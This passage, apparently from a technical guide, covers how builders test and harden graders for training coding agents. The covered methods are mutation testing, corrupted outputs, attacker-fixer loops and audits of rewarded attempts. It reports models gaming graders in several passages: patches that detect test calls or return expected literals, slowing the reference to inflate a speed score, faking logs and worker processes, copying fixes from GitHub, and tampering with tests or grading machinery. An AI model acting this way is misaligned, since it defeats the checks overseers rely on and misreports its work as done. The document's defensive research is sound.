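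The check can reject a correct kernel when large positive and negative numbers cancel. Rounding errors grow with the numbers being added, while the tolerance depends on the final result, which cancellation makes small. In a sum of 4,096 terms, Du and colleagues found that mixed-sign inputs about 300 times the normal size were enough to cause a rejection. Inputs of a single sign can be far larger, because the result and the tolerance grow along with the errors.

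Other researchers had proposed testing kernels with random inputs whose sizes span six powers of ten. Du and colleagues rebuilt that method from its description, and their version caught 86.2% of the faults in a combined set of single operations and whole networks. But it also rejected correct kernels 107 times, and an early version of their own audit had made a similar mistake. In training, each wrongful rejection would be a false negative, and the model would learn to avoid a correct way of adding numbers.

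The remedy is to run every proposed input on several correct programs before adding it to the suite, and to discard any input on which one of them fails. For two of the benchmark's complete networks, this check would reject every input, because the official reference, run at normal precision, differs from its own high-precision result by more than the tolerance allows. The builder has to redesign such a task or drop it.

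### Choosing inputs that catch the most faults

Once the builder has recorded which inputs kill which mutants, choosing a small suite is a covering problem. The simplest method picks the input that kills the most mutants, then repeatedly picks the one that kills the most of those left. Du and colleagues did this for each problem. To check whether the chosen inputs also caught faults that weren't used to choose them, they split each problem's faults in half, chose inputs with one half and scored them on the other.

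| Inputs per problem | All faults caught | Held-out faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 official random inputs | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen input | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen inputs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen inputs | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen inputs | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The 100% is almost true by definition, since a fault counts only if some recorded input killed it. In the more informative held-out figures, two well-chosen inputs clearly beat five random ones. The best pair usually combined an ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular weakness. Neither kind is enough alone. Only ordinary random inputs killed 90 of the mutants, because inputs made up mostly of zeros hide indexing faults. A kernel that reads the wrong position in such an input usually gets another zero.

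The held-out faults come from the same 124 rules, so the 94.8% does not predict how well the inputs would catch a new kind of mistake. In a small but encouraging check, a model wrote optimised kernels for 60 problems. Three kernels were wrong, and the two that failed while running had kinds of bugs that the rules cover.

The same records can show how much a repair to a grader helps. KernelBench-Verified, a hardened version of the benchmark, multiplies the official inputs by several constants and tightens the tolerance to 0.001. These changes raised the share of faults caught by 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from the new inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. Adding more constants still wouldn't make the code for partial blocks run, because multiplying an input by a constant doesn't change its size.

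Du and colleagues asked a model to write targeted inputs that would kill 1,154 mutants the official inputs had missed. The information it was given made a large difference. It killed 42.9% when told only that tests may miss subtle bugs, and 61.0% when told which kinds of fault usually escape and what input sizes are safe. It killed 57.3% when shown ten of the actual faults in the code, perhaps because it aimed its inputs at those ten. The model also had more attempts when told the kinds of fault, so the order of the last two results is uncertain. Either way, a builder who asks a model for tests should describe how programs for that sort of task tend to go wrong.

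### Planting errors in the output

The builder can also put one deliberate error in the reference solution's output, rather than in its code, and check that the grader rejects it. Abrich's edited AppWorld runs, which included the duplicate payment request, are an example. This method suits tasks whose result is a file, a table or a changed database, and it needs no access to the code that produced the result.

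Rajan applied this method to Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark in which agents produce scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A script made 780 wrong versions of the accepted outputs for 40 tasks by scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting files short, filling columns with a constant, or replacing values with "not a number". Each version then went through its task's real grader.

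In 35 tasks, the grader rejected every output that was clearly wrong by more than the stated precision. Five graders were too loose. Four of them accepted outputs that the script had scaled or corrupted by more than the stated precision. The fifth checked only each table's row count and smallest value, so a table with "not a number" for every location earned full reward, even though the task asked where each minimum lay. Rajan repaired four of the five graders so that the reference still passed and every listed error failed. The unrepaired grader accepts a map of magnetic susceptibility whose values are all 1.34 times too large. The usual methods for this problem give inexact values, so an expert in the field has to decide how much error is acceptable.

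Deliberate attacks had found none of these five weaknesses. Single attempts at cheating by a strong model did not exploit them, and a more persistent attacker finished four of the five tasks but earned no reward on any of them. Rajan's explanation is that an attacker looks for a shortcut to the reward, whereas corrupted outputs reveal loose tolerances and fields that the grader never reads. A grader that would accept the right map at 34% too large is little help to an attacker who has no idea what that map looks like, but it might help a model in training whose honest attempts were already close.

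Corrupting outputs tests only how the grader compares answers, not whether its inputs are well chosen. The original grader for `merge` compares lists exactly, so it would reject every corrupted version of `[[1,6]]` and look perfect, though it accepts four wrong programs. Mutating the program tests both the inputs and the comparison. When the builder has the reference solution's code, both methods are worth using, since corrupting outputs needs no compiling and is easy to run across a whole dataset.

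### Rewarding models for tests that kill mutants

Builders increasingly have models write the tests, and a mutation score can serve as the reward for training these models. But a test that always fails kills every mutant, so the reward must also depend on whether the test passes on correct programs.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a bug fix together with a test for it. Fixed rules and a separate model then produced altered versions of the fix. Versions that failed the project's real tests went into a set of known wrong programs, along with failed fixes from the other rollouts in the group. The part of the reward for the test is

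V = k/n + 0.5a + h,

where the test kills k of the n wrong programs, and a is 1 if it kills them all and 0 otherwise. The last term, h, is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong fix from its own rollout, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 if its verdict is right. A wrong program counts as killed only when an assertion in the test fails, so a test that crashes earns nothing for it. The fix itself carries more weight than everything else combined, which means that a rollout with a correct fix always earns more than one without.

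The penalty for rejecting a correct fix looks too small. By this formula, a test that runs the code and then always fails would earn 1.25 out of a possible 1.5 when paired with a correct fix. The trained model did not do this, and its tests accepted 78.0% of correct alternative fixes, up from 60.0% before reinforcement learning. In a variant that penalized each assertion for rejecting correct code, acceptance rose to 84.0%. A builder who borrows the idea would still be safer giving no credit to any test that fails on the reference solution.

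On 270 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, reinforcement learning raised the share solved on the first attempt from 35.2% to 43.0%. Mohsin and colleagues then removed parts of the reward one at a time.

| Training reward | Tasks solved | Accepted fixes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct fix only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Full reward without the mutants | 38.1% | 29.5% |
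| Full reward, with crashes counted as kills | 39.6% | 33.0% |
| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Removing the mutants lowered the rate of correct fixes by 4.9 points, about 13 of the 270 tasks, and the model did slightly worse than when only the fix was rewarded. Counting crashes as kills removed most of the same benefit. The effect on the tests is clearer than the effect on the fixes. Before training, the typical test contained no assertions, so it could not reject any code that ran, but after training it contained 11. A fix counts as correct here if it passes the benchmark's tests, which have many faults themselves.

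This experiment also gives some evidence on whether planted bugs resemble the ones that models produce. The trained model's tests rejected 91.0% of mutants made with the rules used in training and 84.0% of those made with other rules. They rejected 79.0% of the wrong versions written by an unfamiliar model, but only 74.0% of the wrong fixes other systems produced while trying to solve the task. That last figure was 62% before reinforcement learning, so training on mutants did help with real mistakes. But a score on familiar mutants overstates how well the tests will do in use. The builder should measure the tests on wrong programs from a different source, ideally rejected rollouts from the model to be trained.

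Two other projects trained models only to write tests. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a model add tests one at a time and rewarded each test only for killing mutants that the earlier ones had missed. It penalized tests that killed no new mutants, more heavily as the suite grew, and ended the attempt if a test failed on the correct program. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, the trained model's suites killed 74.03% of the mutants with about six tests, compared with 45.53% with between seven and eight tests before training. When the reward was not limited to new mutants, the share of mutants killed fell to 65.1%. Without the penalty, the share stayed high, but the suites grew to 14 tests.

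One of its successes involves a function that decides whether rotating a list can sort it. A mutant of the function skipped rotation by one place. The original model's tests all passed on the mutant because their lists needed either no rotation or rotation by two places. The trained model caught the bug by testing `[2,1]`, which needs rotation by one place.

The share of mutants killed rose by 28.5 points, but the tests improved much less at picking correct programs. When they were used to pick the best of ten candidates, the chosen program was correct for 48.78% of problems, compared with 45.73% for the original model's tests, a difference of five problems out of 164.

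In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the whole suite at once. A suite receives a bonus if no other suite in its group does at least as well with fewer tests, and each test gets credit for the mutants it is the first to kill. On 2,126 Python functions, counting at most five tests per function, the model killed 49.9% of the mutants with an average of 2.6 tests. Their own version of MIST-RL, trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model, killed 31.3% with an average of 4.7. Ockhamareto's score fell to 41.2% without the credit for individual tests and to 40.0% without the bonus for short suites.

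The comparison may favour Ockhamareto, because the researchers had every model write its whole suite at once, while MIST-RL trains a model to add tests step by step. But Ockhamareto also rejected more of the incorrect submissions that people had made to contest problems, 44.6% against MIST-RL's 32.4%. This result is better evidence than the mutant results, since neither model had trained on such faults.

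Ockhamareto's tests were wrong more often than MIST-RL's. On the Python functions, 68.8% of Ockhamareto's tests passed on the correct program, compared with 72.7% of MIST-RL's. On tasks from real repositories, the figures were 57.6% for Ockhamareto and 85.0% for MIST-RL. A builder who uses either model must run every test on the reference solution and discard the ones that fail.

Short test suites are also more useful to a software team than to a reward environment. People have to read and maintain the team's tests, so dropping any that catch no additional planted bugs saves them work. In training, a model can more easily fit a short, fixed suite, so the builder still needs fresh inputs for each grading.

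## Attacking and repairing an environment before training

Planted bugs mostly resemble honest mistakes. To find out how a program written only to earn the reward could get past the grader, the builder can ask a language model to write one. The builder then repairs whatever the model exploited and has it try again, so that the weaknesses come to light before training starts to reward them. One round has five steps:

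1. Ask a model to earn full reward without doing the task, and run its submissions through the real grader.
2. Check by execution that each rewarded submission is wrong.
3. Write a test, or change the grader, to remove the weakness.
4. Run the repaired grader on the reference solution, which must pass, and on the exploit, which must fail. Run other known correct solutions too.
5. Attack the repaired version.

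Suppose the attacker submits the `merge` that doesn't sort, and a second model proposes three tests to block it.

| Proposed test | Reference solution | Exploit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[[5,7],[1,2]]` must give `[[1,2],[5,7]]` | passes | fails | keep |
| `[[5,7],[1,2]]` must give `[[5,7],[1,2]]` | fails | fails | discard, the expected answer is wrong |
| `[[1,4],[2,6]]` must give `[[1,6]]` | passes | passes | discard, it blocks nothing |

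A builder who checked the second test only against the exploit would keep it, even though it fails every correct program. With the first test in place, an attacker that can read the tests may submit a lookup table with four entries. Adding a fifth example would only lengthen the table, so the repair is to draw fresh inputs.

### Checking that an exploit is really wrong

In Rajan's audit of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the attacker received the bug report, the tests it had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, labelled as the answer it must not give. It could propose up to three patches per task. Claude Sonnet 4 got a patch past the tests on 14 tasks. Rajan compared each passing patch with the developers' fix, first line by line and then by running both on the same inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were essentially the developers' fix, which left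 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4% of those audited. One exploit applied its fix only when it detected that a test was calling it, and another returned the literal value the test expected.

Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the fix and three times without it.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the fix | Tasks where it differs on an input the bug report describes |
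|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with excerpt | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with excerpt | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer guide to how many suites accept wrong programs, because a patch that differs from the fix elsewhere may be a valid alternative.

When the attacker couldn't see the excerpt, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the developers' fix, compared with 6 of 141 when it could. If the fix is short, fixing the bug may be the easiest way to pass the tests. The model may also have memorised fixes from such a well-known benchmark. Either way, an audit that counts every pass by an attacker as a hack will mislabel some correct solutions.

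The same 49 test suites are thus 22%, 32% or 58% hackable, depending on the attacker and what it can read. More attempts also raise the rate. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in its three runs with the excerpt, but 35 different tasks across all three. A hackability rate means little unless the report also states who the attacker was, what it could read and how many attempts it made.

Rajan also looked for supporting evidence in the results of 134 systems that other people had submitted to the benchmark. The systems' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap arises because an attacker can only hack tasks whose tests it can pass, and those tasks are easier for everyone. When Rajan compared hackable tasks only with other tasks the attacker could pass, a single run's results were statistically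 indistinguishable from a random selection. Pooling three runs revealed a modest effect (p = 0.014), so leaderboard scores can't replace checking each exploit.

### Most repairs written by models fail

Repairing a task was harder than breaking it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits and ran each test on the reference solution. The reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%). These tests had ordinary faults, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

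A model then judged whether each remaining test would block its exploit. Across four versions of the procedure, it gave 92 positive verdicts, which Rajan checked by running the tests.

| What happened when the test ran | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Reference passed and exploit failed, so the judge was right | 31 |
| Reference failed | 14 |
| Reference and exploit both passed | 16 |
| No clear result | 31 |

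The judge was wrong on 30 of the 61 verdicts that could be checked by execution. Discarding every test that failed on the reference reduced the errors to 16 of the remaining 42. Without that filter, the judge classed seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Eight tasks are too few for a reliable repair rate, but running a test on two programs takes so little compute that a builder has no reason to rely on a judge instead.

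The first version of Rajan's paper, from June 2026, relied on such opinions and reported that 28.6% of tasks were hackable and nine of 11 were repaired. The hackable share fell to 22.4% once he removed the three tasks that only the real fix had passed, and running the repairs did not confirm the repair count. He also found errors in two of his scripts. One read the exploits from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits it tried to block were not the ones that had passed. The other applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests. Neither script raised an error. A repair pipeline should stop when a patch does not apply in full, and should count a skipped check as a failure.

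The November version applies the corrected procedure to data that other people had used or released for training. Rajan had earlier found 60 wrong fixes among the successful attempts used to train the open agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, and a second pass found 264 more. For 290 of the 324, he now has a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails. In a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 rewarded attempts (2.3%) were wrong, and all nine now have such a test. Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work in the same pull request, so patches that didn't address the reported bug earned full reward. Models made all these judgements, and the search was light, so 2.3% is best read as a minimum.

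### Adding an honest solver

An agent that repairs a grader only to stop attacks can succeed by making the grader reject every solution. To prevent this, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents. An attacker has up to three attempts per round and learns from its failures. A fixer edits the grader to block any successful exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the edit only if the solver passes.

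To measure how much needed repair, they first had three frontier models attack 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the graders' code. The models hacked 323 of the tasks, or 16%. A model judge separated hacks from honest solutions, and people who checked the first 49 hackable tasks found no mistakes. Zeng and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, later counted 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. Both papers report 3,632 hacks and the same 238 hackable tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, so the counts probably differ because the teams handled duplicate Terminal-Bench tasks differently.

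Zhong and colleagues let the attacker in the loop read the grader's code, although a model in training would not see it. On one KernelBench task, the code showed that the score was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, so the attacker slowed the reference down and got an enormous score. The grader was built on the false assumption that a submission could not affect the reference. In 49 attempts without the code, a stronger model never tried this exploit. The loop also shares repairs between tasks that use the same grading code, so fixers don't have to rediscover them.

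All three agents were Gemini 3 Flash, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro tested the result on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. Its attack success rate fell from 39.2% to 16.7%. But the share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, so the repaired graders rejected about one in seven solutions that would have passed before. In a task about debugging logistic regression, the fixer added a check that compared gradients with the reference's. The check stopped programs that faked convergence but also rejected honest solutions that added regularisation, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

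Repairs caused a bigger problem in the KernelBench experiment, where the researchers saved time by checking them against the reference solution instead of using a solver. Attack success fell to zero, but in the final raw version so did honest success. The fixer had blocked a standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, which the task instructions recommend but the reference solution never calls. A repair has to accept other correct programs too, and checking against the reference did not test that. After a later edit relaxed two of the restrictions, 98% of Gemini's honest submissions passed and the attacks still failed.

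### Can a weaker model protect against a stronger one?

A builder has to harden an environment with the models available before training, but the model in training may become more capable than any of them. Zeng and colleagues tested this situation on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They first separated each grader from the agent, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model. Each repair had to pass a review, accept stored legitimate solutions, and let a solver that had seen neither the reference nor the grader complete the task.

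Stronger models then made three attempts per task under each condition. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of all attempts:

| Condition | Original | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with published exploit patterns | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

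Separation accounted for most of the protection against published tricks, nearly all of which replace a program that the grader runs. It hardly affected an attacker that could read the grader, because that attacker could look for weak checks instead. Repair helped against this attacker, but the attacker still succeeded at least once on 71.6% of the tasks.

Neither 12.1% nor 63.1% predicts what a model would do in training, where it would not see the grader's code but would get far more than three attempts per task. The figures also do not describe Terminal-Bench as a whole, because they come from a selected group of tasks that Luna could both solve and hack.

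One task shows how each round of attack and repair builds on the last. The agent has to repair a program that shuts down its worker processes and forcibly stops any that don't exit when asked. The grader at first relied on log entries, which the attacker fabricated. Once the grader monitored the processes directly, the attacker rewrote the worker that ignored shutdown requests so that it obeyed them, and later substituted fake workers for the real ones. The fourth repair put the original worker files where the submission could not change them. Opus 5, reading the grader's code, succeeded in all three attempts before the repairs and failed in all three afterwards.

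Progress slowed in later rounds. The success rate of attacks with the grader's code was 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. Collecting up to 15 attacks and then making a single repair, with the same kinds of validation, left the rate at 83.3%. That method cost about $0.24 per task, compared with $1.45 for the full loop, so some of the loop's advantage may come from its larger budget.

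Removing validation from the loop lowered the attack success rate further, to 57.5%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, to 71.2%. A builder who tracks only attack success would prefer this version despite the drop in honest passes.

On 155 SETA tasks, which resemble those that builders generate for training, the full loop cut Opus 5's attack success rate without hints from 90.1% to 35.1%. Its honest pass rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Honest pass rates fell more here than on Terminal-Bench, so the loss on one collection of tasks isn't a reliable estimate of the loss from hardening another.

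### Generating wrong answers without an attacker

Some parts of a grader are simple enough to test with a script. Jaideep Ray's *Before the Model Learns the Bug* does this with *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find faults. Here the program is the grader, and the inputs are mostly wrong answers. A script takes tasks with known answers and corrupts the answers in set ways, for example by putting the right number in the text but a different one at the end, or by printing the expected output instead of returning it. An ordinary grader and a strict one then judge each answer. An answer that only the ordinary grader accepts is a candidate exploit.

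Ray planted typical bugs in three small graders. The grader for arithmetic answers accepted 83.2% of the wrong ones, the grader for commands to outside tools 86.9%, and the grader for short Python functions 55.7%. For the Python grader, Ray also measured how far each repair went:

| Checks in the grader | Wrong programs accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts printed output as evidence | 55 |
| Requires the function to return the answer | 26 |
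| Adds hidden tests | 0 |

Ray planted the bugs, so the acceptance rates do not measure how common such bugs are. The strict grader's acceptance rate of zero means only that it rejected these particular wrong programs.

A strict grader can also reject too many answers. In a trial with existing software, the answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 contained the right value but didn't state it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted no wrong answers but could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, while math-verify could read 90. A third tool, which checks data formats, accepted no wrong answers because it couldn't read any of the 80 answers it received. A builder should therefore count unreadable answers separately and include correct answers in several formats.

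A search procedure that chose from a fixed set of answer templates, with only the reward as feedback, found an exploit for a planted bug within four tries in all 100 arithmetic trials and all 100 tool-command trials. Training allows more tries than that in a single group of 16 rollouts.

### Auditing attempts that already passed

Besides attacking a grader to learn what it would accept, a builder can check what models actually submit when they attempt the tasks in good faith. The builder collects a batch of attempts from the model about to be trained, keeps those that earn full reward, and looks for wrong solutions among them.

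*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this search. For each passing attempt, an agent lists the requirements in the task description, compares them with the submitted code, and writes tests for any requirement it suspects the code violates. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second agent, which must judge by the task description alone, then rejects tests for anything the description does not require.

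TestJack rejected 34.4% of passing attempts from five benchmarks (1,545 of 4,487). The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on the original SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators specifically tried to avoid weak tests. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a music server had to store the locations of album artwork in its database. The submission passed without creating the database column because the only graded test checked that the server could find an image file.

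Rajan also examined passing DeepSWE attempts and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong. The two studies used different attempts and slightly different versions of the benchmark, but most of the gap seems to come from how they confirmed a fault. In Rajan's sample, 542 attempts (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the task, which is close to TestJack's rate. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of those were wrong, and a stricter review kept 12. Rajan calls his count a lower bound, and it looks conservative. TestJack's rate could be too high if its reviewing agent accepts the reference's interpretation of an ambiguous requirement. Neither study had people label the cases, so a builder should have someone read a sample before deciding which figure to believe.

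Ambiguity is common even in carefully written tasks. One DeepSWE task asks for an alert when a monitored service recovers after a set number of successful checks. The reference solution resets its count of successes before sending the alert, so it reports 0, while all seven passing attempts reported 2. The description allows either value. TestJack attributes a failure to the description rather than the attempt when a requirement is unstated and most models miss it. By that rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks had an ambiguous description. The rule can excuse a real mistake that most models share, but it helps the builder find sentences worth rewriting.

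Auditing every attempt is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried auditing up to three attempts per task and running the resulting tests on all the others. This caught 72.4% of the failures found by the full audit at 15.4% of the cost. However, only about half of its rejections matched the full audit. The cheaper method is useful for finding tasks that need attention, but its tests need another review before being used to assign rewards.

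### What 404 hours of expert repair left behind

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and retired another 89. In the last stage, one model compared each task's description with its tests and fix, while another examined strong agents' failed attempts to see whether the agent or the task was at fault. Together they flagged 200 tasks. The second model found 39 that the first had missed, because some unfair tests become apparent only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and fails.

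Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours on the flags, about two hours per flagged task. They rejected many of the flags, most often claims that a description gave away the solution. Where a description omitted something the tests required, they added the requirement without revealing how the developers had met it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then tried to solve the edited version from the text alone. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed.

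The changes to individual tasks fall into six groups:

| Main fault | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description omits | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading set-up or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Dan and colleagues also cut off the network during attempts, after a model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. Without access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They now grade submissions in a fresh container. Some agents that could not download a software library had forged one outside their patch, and their submissions passed in the old container but failed in the fresh one. In the released set of 642 tasks, every reference solution passes and every empty patch fails.

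Most of these repairs help correct solutions pass. The engineers did not write new tests for weak suites, so they could only retire tasks whose tests they knew were inadequate. Rajan then attacked 100 of the repaired tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, once with the tests visible and once without, and hacked 23. One exploit was a table of the 16 database queries in the tests. Another was a security option that rejected only the two dangerous arguments in the tests. On 35 more tasks, a patch passed the tests, but Rajan's checks of whether it was correct were inconclusive. All 23 hacked tasks now have an extra test that the reference passes and the exploit fails.

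Expert review had made the benchmark fairer, but it was still easy to cheat. Its tasks are also a poor measure of difficulty, since the best system now solves 99.4% of them. That matters less to a builder who wants tasks a model can learn from.

### When to stop, and what to release

The simplest stopping rule is to stop when the attacker fails. Zhong and colleagues stop after three failed attempts in a round, which is weak evidence that the environment is secure. An attacker that succeeds in 63% of independent attempts will still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence takes about 60 failures in a row. Even then, the result applies only to that attacker. On one KernelBench task, Zeng and colleagues' loop stopped after five repairs, and Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the computation to a processor that the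 grader wasn't timing.

The following rules for stopping draw on these studies:

- Count attempts on the current version of the grader only, and start again after every repair.
- Let the attacker read the grader's code in the early rounds, when it is most useful for finding weaknesses. Finish with rounds in which it sees only what a model in training would see.
- Use a different and preferably stronger model for the last attack, and keep its attempts out of the repair loop until then.
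- Stop repairing, and retire the task, if no change to the grader can settle the matter. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

Before releasing an environment for training, the builder should confirm that:

- The reference solution passes repeatedly under the load expected in training.
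- An empty submission and every exploit found so far fail.
- All stored legitimate solutions pass, and a solver that has seen neither the tests nor the reference can still complete the task.
- Honest success has not fallen noticeably since before the repairs. If it has, someone should read the rejected solutions.
- The record states the grader's version, the attackers, what they could read, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

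The stored exploits and solutions then serve as a regression suite for the grader. Designers should rerun it after any change to the tests, the container or the libraries, and should attack the environment again before using it with a much stronger model.

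## What weak tests do during training, and how to watch for it

Even after careful repair, a grader will probably accept some wrong programs. The share of reward that goes to those programs depends on the grader and on how often the model gets the task right.

### How much of the reward pays for wrong code

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and 5% of them are correct. The grader accepts all 50 correct attempts and 2% of the 950 wrong ones, which is 19. So 19 of the 69 rewards, or 27.5%, go to wrong code. If half the attempts were correct, the same grader would accept 500 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, and only about 2% of the rewards would go to wrong code.

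In general, let p be the share of attempts that are correct, α the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts, and β the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The hacked share is

h = (1 − p)β / (pα + (1 − p)β).

The table assumes that the grader accepts every correct attempt (α = 1).

| Correct attempts | Hacked share if the grader accepts 2% of wrong attempts | Share of wrong attempts it may accept if the hacked share is to stay at 5% |
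|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 0.28% |
| 20% | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 5.3% |

Hard tasks therefore need much stricter graders. To keep the hacked share at 5%, a grader for tasks the model solves 5% of the time must be 19 times as strict as one for tasks it solves half the time. Unfair tests also raise the hacked share. If the grader in the first example also rejected a fifth of the correct attempts, the share would rise from 27.5% to 32.2%.

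Training compares attempts within a group, so the distribution of wrong passes across groups also matters. If each group has 16 attempts, 5% of attempts are correct, and the tests accept 2% of wrong ones, then about 18% of the groups with any passes have only wrong passes. All the positive advantage in those groups goes to wrong code. This estimate assumes that grading errors are independent, but a fixed test suite's errors are not.

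The 2% figure also depends on which wrong programs the model writes. Training changes those programs, so a builder should measure the figure on attempts by the current model.

### Training on weak and strong tests

Zhang compared training a model with weak tests to training it with stronger ones. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 generated tests per problem. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, rewarding one copy using the original tests and the other using only the added tests. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds, then repeated the whole experiment with two other models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and main analysis before collecting the data.

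On 292 held-out problems, graded with extra tests of the same kind, the copy trained on strong tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the other copy (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap below 1.5 points would count as no meaningful harm. Both copies improved on the original model by about two points, so the small gap doesn't mean that training failed in both.

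Yet the weak tests had rewarded a lot of wrong code. About 15% of the attempts they rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%, so roughly 7% of the rewards went to wrong programs. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an invalid input. For the other two models, 45.37% and 62.78% of the rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests were wrong, though Zhang audited the second figure less thoroughly.

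Zhang argues that the weak tests did so little damage because they rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones. The share of suspect passes was about the same at the end of training as at the start. On most of the problems where a particular wrong output kept earning reward, that output was already about as common among the untrained models' suspect passes. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. Runs of 800 steps with two of the models also showed no growth in the share of suspect passes, although for one of them the analysis could easily have missed a moderate rise.

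The result covers small models, short problems and one family of benchmarks. The design could not reliably detect a gap of 0.2 to 1.5 points. An exploratory analysis found a gap of 1.6 points on held-out problems whose original tests were weak, but the gap was reversed in one of the other models.

The small average effect may not generalise. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic grading errors in a simple task whose true answers they could check. Depending on the pattern of errors, training slowed, plateaued early or collapsed. The overall error rate did not predict which outcome occurred, so two graders that accept the same share of wrong programs can have very different effects on training.

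Zhang also found a way to identify weak test suites before training, using little compute. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted well which problems would later reward wrong code (rank correlation 0.80). About half of the suspect rewards came from 18 of the 250 problems, so a builder can start by repairing those.

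### Training agents that can look for the answer

*The Verification Horizon* describes a much less benign case. The Qwen Team trained agents on repository tasks after removing later commits from the history and cutting off the network where a task didn't need it. The team then classified the agents' behaviours and compared the pass rates of rollouts with each behaviour. The overall pass rate was 59.99%.

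| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Tampering with tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the grading machinery | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Writing the patch to suit the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
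| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |

Only the last two behaviours were associated with above-average success, and the team concludes that hardening the environment had reduced the advantage of the others. That conclusion is reasonable, but a below-average pass rate does not show that a behaviour has stopped helping agents pass. Agents may tamper mainly on tasks they would otherwise fail, in which case a 41% pass rate is a large improvement.

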